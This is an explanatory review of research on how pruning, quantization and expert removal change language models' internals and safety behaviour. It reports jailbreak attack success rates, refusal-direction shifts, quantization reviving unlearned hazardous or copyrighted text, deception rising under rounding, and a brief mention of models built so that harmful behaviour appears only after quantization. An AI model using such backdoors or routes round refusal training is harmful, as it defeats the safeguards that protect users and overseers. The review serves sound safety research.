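It also doesn't explain which layers are damaged most. The paper reports that the middle layers are the most sensitive. This is true on average, but magnitude pruning reduced explained variance and selective removal even more in the late layers. Yet the local disturbance $\varepsilon^2$ was smallest in the middle layers. The researchers infer that most of the damage in these layers comes from earlier ones, as does most of the error in quantized models. With Wanda, pruning the early layers less and the later ones more, while keeping the total amount of pruning the same, lowered perplexity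 from 212 to 148.

An SAE can reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model no longer works. Borobia and colleagues applied an official SAE to Gemma 3 1B after the pruning method Wanda had removed half the model's weights. The SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, up from 1.1% before pruning, and they recommend continuing to use it on such models. But pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020. The SAE may have scored well because massive activations make up most of the variance in Gemma 3's residual stream, so an SAE can get a good score by reproducing those and little else.

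At the other extreme, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* rejects an SAE only when its relative error reaches 1, meaning the error is as large as the activation. This limit is very lenient, though it does exclude the inverted GPT-2 from the pruning experiments.

### Rotated or replaced?

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a crosscoder, a method somewhere between the two described at the start. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, and it gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the feature belongs mainly to the first. If it is long in both, the models share the feature, and the cosine between the two directions shows whether the direction has changed.

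They studied BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, two models that answer questions about images. They compressed the parts that process the image and pass it to the language model, by rounding to 4 bits or by removing half the weights with Wanda.

| Model and method | Features shared with the original (%) | Average cosine of shared features |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA, 4 bits | 64 | 0.69 |
| BLIP-VQA, Wanda | 98 | 0.10 |
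| LLaVA, 4 bits | 76 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA, Wanda | 92 | 0.47 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps features but rotates them, while rounding replaces more features and leaves the rest better aligned. They report a similar contrast for circuits. They used patching to measure how much each component mattered, then compared the 25 most and 25 least important components before and after compression. In BLIP-VQA, about 22 of the top 25 were the same after rounding and 21 after pruning. Of the bottom 25, only about 7 were the same after rounding, compared with 18 after pruning.

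The circuit result is therefore mainly about components that hardly matter, though rounding also changed the order within the top 25 more. The feature result has several weaknesses:

- The researchers trained crosscoders with at least 3,072 features on only 672 pairs of images, and many of the features were never active.
- They set the limits for "shared" separately for each method. A feature that is equally strong in both models falls within the limits for pruning but just outside those for rounding.
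- A cosine of 0.10 is close to a right angle, so it is doubtful whether such a feature is still the same one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their directions were unrelated or even opposite.
- *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that the kind of sparsity penalty used here can make shared features look specific to one model, which could exaggerate the number of replaced features.

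These results seem to conflict with Duan's finding that pruning and rounding damage the same features, but the two studies measured different things. With a fixed SAE, the correlation falls whether a feature has rotated or disappeared, so the same features could be vulnerable to both methods but change in different ways. The conditions also differed, since Duan compared mild pruning with 6-bit rounding at similar perplexity in language models, while Elluru and colleagues compared much stronger compression in image models, where pruning also reduced accuracy more than rounding did.

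### Why neuron counts barely change

Singh and Sajjad (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They quantized six models to 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes and counted dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero on every example. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost none at any precision. Calibration error fell slightly in some cases and rose slightly in others.

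This is compatible with widespread blurring of features. A neuron counts as dead only if it never activates on the dataset, and rounding errors rarely cause that. The feature in the six-token example has a correlation of only 0.87, but it is still active and its average activation is unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, almost half of the features degraded at 6 bits, but none fell below a correlation of 0.5. The count also stays the same if some neurons die and equally many dead ones become active, just as accuracy stays the same when flips cancel out. Calibration, like accuracy, is an average over many predictions.

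The rounding methods also differ. The 8-bit version of bitsandbytes keeps outlier dimensions at 16 bits, and its 4-bit version rounds weights in small groups. Both are gentler than Duan's method, which uses a single step size for each output.

Singh and Sajjad did find changes in their finer measurements. On a set of yes/no questions, they counted the neurons that contributed most to each prediction in the first, middle and last layers. In Mistral-7B, the number fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits, and in the first layer alone from 513 to 142. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it rose from 966 to 1,104. Phi-2's accuracy on film reviews dropped by 17% at 8 bits, although its share of dead neurons in the first layer changed by only 0.01 percentage points.

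## Why does compression change refusal and truthfulness?

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Compression changes how often the models refuse, but studies disagree on whether it makes refusal more or less common. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compressed three models with 13 billion weights to half their size and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and ethics. With one exception, rounding the weights to 8 bits changed every score by less than 3 points out of 100. Removing half the weights of Llama 2's chat version lowered its toxicity score by 10 to 32 points and its ethics score by 15 to 40, depending on the pruning method.

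Pruning and 8-bit quantization saved the same amount of memory, but pruning did more damage overall. The pruned chat models also lost 13 to 19 points on MMLU, while the 8-bit versions lost none, so pruning may have made the models worse at everything, including safety. The scoring can also make a broken model look safe, because Hong and colleagues count any answer outside the expected options as a refusal, and their privacy test treats refusals as safe. Pruning improved the base Llama 2 model's stereotype score by up to 40 points, perhaps because the model stopped giving usable answers.

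Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that pruning can increase refusal. They put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates, which use role-play and similar tricks to get around safety training. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers of three models with 7 billion weights each. With 20% of the attention weights removed, Llama 2's chat model refused 8.5% more often on average. At 30%, it refused less often than the original. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral hardly changed. Incoherent answers can't explain the gain, because the researchers counted them as successful attacks.

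These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' because the amounts of pruning differed greatly. Attention makes up about a third of the weights in each layer of Llama 2 7B, so removing 20% of the attention weights removes only about 7% of the layer.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that mild pruning makes the model less distractible. In the pruned Llama 2, the words of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding template. Both this effect and refusal peaked at 20% pruning. But this is a correlation across a few pruning levels in one model, and a slightly weakened model might instead refuse more because it is worse at following an elaborate scenario. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and pruning added at most seven refusals.

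### Which weights matter for refusal

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of the weights from the same Mistral model that ordinary pruning had hardly affected. They chose weights that were more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. The model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 22.7% to 46.0%, and its general helpfulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of ten.

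The odds of refusing rose about 11-fold for harmful requests and threefold for harmless ones, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't fully explain the change. Si and colleagues argue that the model still understands unsafe requests, because it predicts the words of those requests about as well as before. That is weak evidence, since a model can predict a sentence well without recognising it as harmful. They also found that the opening words of unsafe answers became less likely and refusal phrases more likely, which fits the change in behaviour better.

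The choice of which weights to remove matters a great deal. Removing the same share uniformly, in a single pass, reduced helpfulness to 2.70 and left 11.2% of answers unsafe, while the best targeted version left 1.2% unsafe.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, that about 3% of the weights in Llama 2's chat models were responsible for much of their refusal behaviour. Removing those weights weakened refusal but only mildly affected general ability. Removing the weights that mattered least for safety slightly improved resistance to jailbreaks, which fits Hasan and colleagues' result. Ordinary pruning methods don't target either group, so they may weaken or strengthen refusal depending on which weights they remove.

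### The refusal direction

Most studies of how refusal works inside a model use the direction from the first section, which is the average residual stream on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Researchers compute this difference at every layer and at several tokens near the end of the prompt, then keep the one that best controls refusal. Adding it to the residual stream makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

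Chhabra and Khalili found a refusal direction in every compressed version of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that they examined. Quantization with LLM.int8() or AWQ left it at the same layer and token, within about 8 degrees of the original direction (a cosine of at least 0.99). Pruning half the weights reduced the cosine to between 0.34 and 0.90 and usually changed the best layer or token. They conclude that this shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does.

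The idea is plausible, but the paper's own attack results don't fit it well. If pruning turns the direction but later layers still respond to the old one, they receive a weaker signal. With a cosine of 0.35 and an unchanged length, the signal would be 35% as strong. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in three tests. The first kept the model's normal chat format but changed how it sampled its answers. The other two used bare requests and requests with added text designed to defeat refusal.

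| Version | Cosine with original | Chat format | Bare request | Added attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | – | 0.6 | 16 | 9 |
| Wanda, safety data | 0.351 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Wanda, general data | 0.539 | 2.2 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | 1.0 | 60 | 35 |
| Llama 3, original | – | 5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wanda, safety data | 0.732 | 7.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wanda, general data | 0.902 | 11.2 | 4 | 13 |

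Two pruned versions of Llama 2 have nearly the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, but they differ in how often they complied with harmful requests sent without the chat format. One complied 17% of the time, and the other, which was pruned by magnitude, complied 60% of the time. In the normal chat format, even the magnitude-pruned model almost always refused.

The calibration data predicts the results better than the cosine. For both Llamas, calibrating Wanda on refusal examples moved the direction further than calibrating it on general instructions, yet left the model safer against added attack text. The refusal examples probably help Wanda keep the weights needed for refusal, just as maths questions protected maths ability. But the advantage may be smaller on other kinds of requests, because the refusal examples and the test prompts came from the same collection.

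The cosines are also hard to interpret. Directions from different layers or tokens can differ within one uncompressed model, and if two candidates control refusal almost equally well, a small disturbance can change which one is selected. Chhabra and Khalili could have measured how much the original model's candidates differ from one another for comparison. Llama 3 pruned with general data is the only pruned version whose direction stayed at the same layer and token. Its cosine of 0.902, an angle of about 26 degrees, is therefore the fairest measure of how far pruning turns the direction. Cosine also ignores length, so the signal could become half as strong while the cosine stayed at 0.99.

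Chhabra and Khalili measured attack success only for models whose refusal direction had changed, which excluded all the quantized ones. They therefore can't show that models with a stable direction stay safer, and they rely on Hong and colleagues for that comparison. Their test used only 100 prompts and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", so garbled text would count as a success. This could have inflated the magnitude-pruned model's 60% attack success rate, since that model was also weaker on ordinary tasks. It averaged about 54% across five of them, compared with about 60% for the model pruned with Wanda using safety data.

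The single direction may also be less central in other model families. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions had the strongest effect in Llama models, the only family Chhabra and Khalili tested. It also found partly separate directions for refusing unsafe requests and for refusing questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

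### Putting the direction back

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models. In one layer, they changed the matrices that write to the residual stream so that the outputs became slightly stronger along the original refusal direction. They report that this reduced attack success by up to 41% in relative terms.

The absolute gains are modest. For Llama 2 pruned with safety data, a 41% reduction means about 10 of the 100 bare requests succeeded instead of 17. For the magnitude-pruned model, the 20% reduction leaves about 48 successes out of 100, three times as many as in the original model. Some of the Llama 3 results are inconsistent. The version pruned with safety data failed on 1 of the 100 bare requests, and a single failure can't fall by 18.4%.

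It is also doubtful that the method restores what pruning removed. Attacks succeeded less often on the first repaired model than on the unpruned original, where 16 succeeded, so the repair may simply push any model towards refusal. Accuracy on five standard tasks hardly changed, but those tasks don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and such refusals doubled after Si and colleagues' pruning. Applying the same repair to the original model and strengthening a random direction in the pruned one would help determine whether the repair reverses specific damage from pruning.

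### Refusal or incoherence?

Elluru and colleagues avoided the problem with phrase matching by having another language model judge whether each answer was coherent. Their benchmark, VLMSafe-420, pairs 420 harmful inputs with harmless counterparts. The harmful part can be the text, the image, or text inside the image. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B:

| Version | Genuine refusal (%) | Incoherent (%) | Complied (%) |
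|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0 | 61.0 |
| Wanda, 30% removed | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

After half its weights were removed, the model refused much less but also complied less, because it often produced nonsense. A test that counted only harmful answers would rate this model safer than the original. If a test checked only for refusal phrases, it might count all the nonsense as successful attacks and report a 78% success rate. The 4-bit model genuinely refused about 21 fewer prompts, a drop of about 5 percentage points, and its answers mostly stayed coherent.

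Elluru and colleagues then used activation patching to find the 30 components that mattered most for refusal. Removing half the weights in those components lowered genuine refusal to 32.5%, compared with 32.6% for randomly chosen components. The projector, which passes image information to the language model, had the highest patching score, but pruning it alone left genuine refusal at 35.8%.

They conclude that refusal is spread across the middle and later layers. But a component can be essential and still work with half its weights, just as some layers that patching identifies as important tolerate rounding well. The patching scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper describes copying states from harmless prompts into harmful ones, which should weaken refusal, but presents the scores as measures of how much refusal returned. Wei and colleagues' 3% is consistent with a distributed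 mechanism, because they selected individual weights, which can lie in every layer.

In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve refusal during dynamic pruning, in which the model skips different channels (individual inputs to its weight matrices) depending on the prompt. Their method compares a prompt's early activations with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If the activations are more similar to the averages for harmful prompts, the method keeps the channels that are most active on such prompts.

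With 30% pruning, Llama 2's chat model refused 57% of the time under this method, compared with 38% under ordinary dynamic pruning and 32% under random pruning. Patel and colleagues describe the protected channels as alignment-critical circuits, but they selected the channels only by how active they were. Some may just help the model understand such prompts. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the paper's text and table give different figures for the share of harmful prompts the model failed to refuse. That share falls from 35.3% to 21.6% in the text, but only from 31.3% to 25.4% in the table.

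### When rounding changes refusals

Quantized models can refuse different requests even when the refusal direction is stable. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the key-value cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, and tested several models on 320 harmful prompts. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 12% of the requests it had previously refused (about 25), but its refusal rate still rose from 65.3% to 76.6% because it refused about 61 requests it had previously complied with. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% at 4 bits, but it stopped refusing 20.2% of the requests it had originally refused.

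These changes in both directions resemble the flips on ordinary benchmarks and suggest that compression adds noise to decisions that were already close. They don't fit the explanation that rounding only weakens one refusal signal. At 2 bits, though, Llama's refusal rate fell to 34.7% and 72.2% of its original refusals disappeared, which looks more like general damage.

Compression also affects some kinds of unwanted behaviour more than others. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), rounding Qwen3-4B to 4 bits increased both deceptive answers and compliance with harmful requests, though the model still followed instructions well. Deception was more sensitive to rounding than refusal was. This result comes from one small model with 300 prompts per test, but it suggests that measuring refusal alone isn't enough to assess safety.

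Models that reason before answering may be especially vulnerable to compression when they have little room to reason. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studied safety-trained reasoning models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights. With 512 tokens of reasoning, rounding to 4 bits reduced the share of safe answers from 40% to 10%, while 8-bit versions lost only 3–7%. Longer reasoning helped, and a quantized model with 2,048 tokens was nearly as safe as the original with 1,024. If rounding errors mainly accumulated from token to token, longer reasoning should have made safety worse. The extra tokens may give the model more chances to identify a harmful request, though safety scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

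### Does a quantized model still know what is true?

A model can also give a false answer while its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked original and quantized models to label simple statements as true or false. Most 4-bit versions were nearly as accurate as the originals. On plain affirmative statements, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.2% at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. The main exception was Qwen2.5-14B with AWQ, whose accuracy on statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7%.

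They then put one of several instructions before each statement, telling the model to be honest, be neutral or lie. The instructions to lie often produced false answers. To see what the model represented internally, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the residual stream at each layer. They trained it on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy approached 100% in the upper layers at both 16 and 4 bits, whether the model was told to be honest or to lie.

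Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models "know" the truth but are very susceptible to misleading prompts. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The full-precision models also gave false answers when told to lie, so quantization didn't create the weakness. A model that lies when told to is following instructions, and it can't do so reliably unless it can tell true statements from false ones. The experiment is therefore little help in explaining why a quantized model might state a falsehood without being told to.

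The probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses this information to answer. When accuracy is close to 100%, a probe also can't detect a small loss of clarity. Another measurement by Fu and colleagues suggests such a loss, since true and false statements were most clearly separated in the original model. The statements were also easy. Testing the probe on facts that a model gets right at 16 bits and wrong at 4 bits would be more informative, because the model's answers to these change without any instruction to lie.

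Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, depend heavily on how readily a model answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. For Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit rounding lowered the share of truthful answers by less than one percentage point, from 60.1%, but lowered the share of informative answers from 27.5% to about 23.5%. One 2-bit version was about as truthful as the original, and 44.2% of its answers were informative. Its combined score, the product of the two percentages, was 26.4%, compared with 16.5% for the original, although it did worse on the multiple-choice version of the test.

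Fu and colleagues also tried DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of later and earlier layers to favour factual answers. It raised the 4-bit AWQ model's combined score from 13.9% to 17.5% and the original model's from 16.5% to 24.1%. The original gained more, so DoLa improves factual answering in general rather than specifically undoing the damage from rounding.

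## Why can rounding undo part of a model's training?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, for example to hold conversations, refuse harmful requests or forget copyrighted books. This later training often changes each weight very little, and rounding can erase these changes. Suppose the later training moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318 and the rounding step is 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the rounded weight is the same as it would have been without the later training.

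A weight close to a rounding boundary behaves differently. Moving it from 0.347 to 0.353 takes it past 0.35, so the rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4, and a change of 0.006 becomes a change of 0.1. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, the probability that a shift $\delta$ crosses one is

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{|\delta|}{S} \qquad \text{for } |\delta| < S$$

where $S$ is the step. In this example it is 6%. At 8 bits, a group whose largest weight is 0.70 has a step of only 0.0055, so a shift of 0.006 always changes the stored value.

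A 6% chance of a jump of 0.1 averages out to 0.006, exactly the original change. Suppose training raises 10,000 weights by 0.006 each and all their inputs equal 1, so the output rises by 60. After rounding, about 9,400 of the changes disappear and about 600 grow to 0.1, so the output still rises by about 60, give or take 2 or 3. Rounding can therefore erase nearly all the individual changes and still preserve their combined effect.

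### Forgotten text that comes back

The best-known failure involves unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific material from a model without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on two models with 7 billion weights each in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They tried to remove BBC news articles from a version of Llama 2 and the Harry Potter novels from ICLM-7B.

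Three of the methods used gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely. The other three used negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant that limits how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. One version of each approach had no protection for other knowledge. Another continued training the model on text it should keep, and the third penalized changes to its predictions on that text.

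This table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
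| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Across both datasets, the four methods that protected other knowledge left 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 4-bit percentages seem to use the quantized original model as the baseline. For gradient ascent with the penalty, Zhang and colleagues report that 89% of the novels' text came back, which matches 75.6 divided by 85.3. Measured against the full-precision original, the figure would be 76%.

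GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding on the news articles. Gradient ascent without protection also destroyed the rest of the model's knowledge, which is the only reason its effect seemed to remain fully intact after rounding to 4 bits.

Zhang and colleagues think rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. It typically uses a learning rate of about 0.00001 or less, and protecting other knowledge further discourages large changes. Most weights then round to the same 4-bit values as before unlearning, so the quantized model is nearly a copy of the quantized original. They say a change must exceed the gap between neighboring 4-bit values to survive, but this is too strict, because a much smaller change can move a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. One result on the news data fits their explanation especially well. Rounding the model unlearned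 by gradient ascent with continued training also raised its score on knowledge it was supposed to keep, from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the quantized original's 48.2.

### Is sharing the same values enough to explain it?

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared the weights of a Llama 2 model before and after it unlearned the news articles. The average weight moved by only 0.00003, and at 4 bits, at least 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same value as before.

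At 8 bits, about 99% did too. Yet the 8-bit models in the earlier study did not regain the forgotten material, so a large overlap can't be the whole cause. Mishra and Mehreen used a single rounding step for each matrix or for the whole model, which is coarser than practical quantizers. But even with a step of 0.001, about 17 times finer than their 8-bit one, the formula above implies only 3% of the weights would change.

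Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. They argue that unlearning works only within a narrow range of weights, so any sufficiently large disturbance brings the text back. For a rounding error $E$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ that measures forgetting changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(W+E)-\mathcal{L}(W) \approx g^{\top}E + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\top}HE$$

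where $g$ is the slope and $H$ the curvature at the unlearned weights. When they moved the weights in random directions, the forgetting loss changed much more sharply than the loss on text the model should keep. Rounding errors are about 18 times as large at 4 bits as at 8, so the curvature term is over 300 times as large. That would explain why 8 bits are usually safe, even though most of the individual changes disappear there too.

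Both causes may contribute. Adding random noise to an unlearned model, as large as the 4-bit rounding error, would help separate them. If the text came back as strongly as it does after rounding, the fragility of unlearning would be the better explanation.

Recovery also varies a lot between tests. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The average weight changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap in the 4-bit grid, so 0.1% to 2% of the weights should have crossed a rounding boundary. But quantization changed accuracy on the forgotten questions by only −2.7 to +13.3 percentage points. After gradient ascent, for instance, quantization raised Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 26% to 31%, compared with 76.3% before unlearning.

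### Making unlearning last

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which raises the learning rate about tenfold and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. Combined with gradient ascent and the penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit model's reproduction of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With gradient ascent and continued training, truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization. The researchers also found SURE very sensitive to its settings.

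In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) also used larger updates, but confined them to low-rank adapters, each a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. This restriction limits the side effects of a learning rate of 0.0001 or more. Their 4-bit models still reproduced almost none of the Harry Potter text, and one of them kept more of its other knowledge than a model trained with ordinary unlearning (58.10 compared with 50.17).

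Sadhu and colleagues went further and enlarged every small change in selected MLP layers to the width of the narrowest gap. The biology answers did not return after quantization, but the same was true without the enlargement, when accuracy was 51.3% before quantization and about 50.5% after.

*QUAIL* tries to keep rounding from undoing unlearning by pushing the model's logits at least half a point away from the original model's. This doesn't require any single weight to move far. With one setting, reproduction of the news articles still rose from 0 to 24.2 at 4 bits, almost the same as without the remedy. In the settings with little recovery, the model had barely forgotten anything before rounding.

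Unlearning can also survive rounding with methods that don't simply enlarge the updates. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and trained only selected layers. On the news articles, with gradient ascent and the penalty, their 4-bit model forgot roughly as well as SURE's and scored 38.9 on knowledge to keep, compared with 32.5 for SURE. *KUDA* (2026), which alters a model's internal representations of the unwanted material, found that rounding to 8 or 4 bits did not consistently bring that material back.

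In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), knowledge of the news articles rose 9.4 points to 28.8 at 4 bits, still below the 35.4 of a quantized model that had never trained on them. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit models generally remembered more than 8-bit ones even with its more selective method, so the problem isn't fully solved.

### Why other training usually survives

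Ordinary fine-tuning also makes small changes, yet chat models still work after their weights are rounded to 4 bits. The calculation with 10,000 weights suggests that this is because training moves many weights in a coordinated direction, and enough of them cross a rounding boundary to preserve the overall movement. *BitDelta* (2024) supports this indirectly. It kept only the sign of each weight's change from fine-tuning and gave all the changes in a matrix the same size. The models kept most of what they had learned, including from training on human feedback, so the exact size of each change can't matter much.

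In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) measured how much of the weight change from training survives rounding in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on number sequences written by a copy of it that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained model named the panda as its favourite animal with a probability of 53–56%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. Two 4-bit quantizers, HQQ and NF4, preserved 99.8% and 99.4% of the weight change along its original direction, much as the boundary calculation predicts.

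The preference itself was far less stable. HQQ raised the panda probability to 61–67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, even though their rounding errors were almost the same size. When HQQ's errors were shuffled within groups of 64 weights, the preference, measured relative to the neutral models, ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. So a learned change can survive almost completely in the weights while the rest of the rounding error strengthens or weakens the behaviour.

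When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that openly praised pandas, the choice of quantizer hardly affected their preference for pandas. But that training took 9 steps instead of 342, so the size of the weight changes may explain the difference.

Safety training doesn't seem to vanish at 4 bits either, which fits with the refusal direction staying stable under quantization. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. None changed significantly at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often when given a compliant opening (24.2%, up from 18.0%). Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (34.8%, down from 45.0%), and the third model didn't change significantly.

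Llama did not comply more after rounding, which suggests that rounding does not simply undo safety training. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift. This suggests that the shift depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, as in the panda experiment. Work that Kaya cites shows that people can also deliberately build models whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

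### When the weights start on the grid

The averaging argument fails if the weights sit on grid points before the extra training. A weight of exactly 0.3 is 0.05 away from the nearest boundary, so rounding removes a change of 0.006. If all 10,000 weights in the earlier example started on grid points, the output would not change, instead of rising by 60.

Developers run into this problem when they fine-tune a published model and store the result in the same format. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained an adapter for a 120-billion-weight Nvidia model to improve its work as a coding agent. The typical weight change was only 1.5% of a rounding step in the 16-bit format, and 2.6% of the weights moved far enough to round to a new value. Measured by its norm, or overall size, 34% of the update survived. In a release that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights,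 7% survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

One solution was to round the weights at every training step, so that training could adjust the part of the update that would survive rounding. The resulting 16-bit model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, up from 60.7. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data kept the same share of its update but lost most of its benchmark gain.

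Even rounding to 8 bits can remove almost all of the effect of fine-tuning. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to use a distinctive conversational style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Rounding to an 8-bit format lowered the score to 1.081, while general ability held steady. When they chose the grid that minimised the error in the weights, the score fell to 0.260, close to its value before fine-tuning.

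DeepSeek originally released the model in 8 bits, and Yu and colleagues converted it to 16 before training. The grid with the smallest error was therefore probably close to the original one, so rounding to it would return most weights to their old values. This inference would explain why a more accurate grid did more harm. Choosing the grid to preserve the sign of as many changes as possible brought the score back to 1.718, even though the weight error was larger than with ordinary rounding.

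### Forecasting the loss

Unlike most explanations of compression damage, this one gives numerical predictions before anyone runs the quantized model. They depend only on the rounding step, the size of the weight changes and whether the weights start on grid points. Rounding to 4 bits should erase more of the training than rounding to 8, and training at a higher learning rate should help preserve it. GPTQ and AWQ shouldn't preserve tiny updates, because their grids are just as coarse.

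Zhang and colleagues worked out their explanation after seeing the results, so those results are a weak test of it. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) studied robot-control models trained directly in bfloat16, which rounds away any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. Here the researchers made a prediction before any run, using the learning rate to calculate the minimum share of weights that a training step would leave unchanged.

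At a learning rate of 0.0001, rounding was predicted to erase at least 12% of updates, and the measured share was 79–99%. It was far above the minimum because most updates are much smaller than the learning rate allows. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the measured share rose to 96–99.95%. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training reduced it to at most 0.2%. *Ristretto* (2016) had already used this remedy for image networks.

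These forecasts are about weights, and behaviour is harder to predict. The boundary calculation correctly predicts that both HQQ and NF4 will preserve the panda training on average, but it can't be used to predict which will make the model name the panda more often.

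## What changes when whole experts are removed?

Removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model leaves every other weight unchanged. The damage occurs because other experts now process the tokens that would have used the missing ones, and the layer combines the remaining experts' outputs in different proportions.

### One deletion, step by step

Take a layer with four experts that runs two of them per token. For one token, the router's scores and the experts' outputs (shortened to two numbers) are:

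| Expert | Router score | Share of the sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.60 | (5, 0) |
| B | 0.32 | 0.40 | (0, 3) |
| C | 0.16 | not used | (6, 0) |
| D | 0.04 | not used | (−2, 1) |

The layer runs A and B and rescales their scores to add up to one. It adds 0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 3) = (3, 1.2) to the residual stream.

If we delete A, B becomes the router's first choice and C its second. Their scores of 0.32 and 0.16 rescale to shares of 0.67 and 0.33, so the layer adds (2, 2). This vector is 12% shorter than the original and points 23 degrees away from it. Part of the change comes from B's larger share, even though B's weights stayed the same. If we delete B instead, A and C get shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the layer adds (5.25, 0), which is 62% longer than the original and points 22 degrees away from it. Deleting C or D doesn't change the layer's output for this token.

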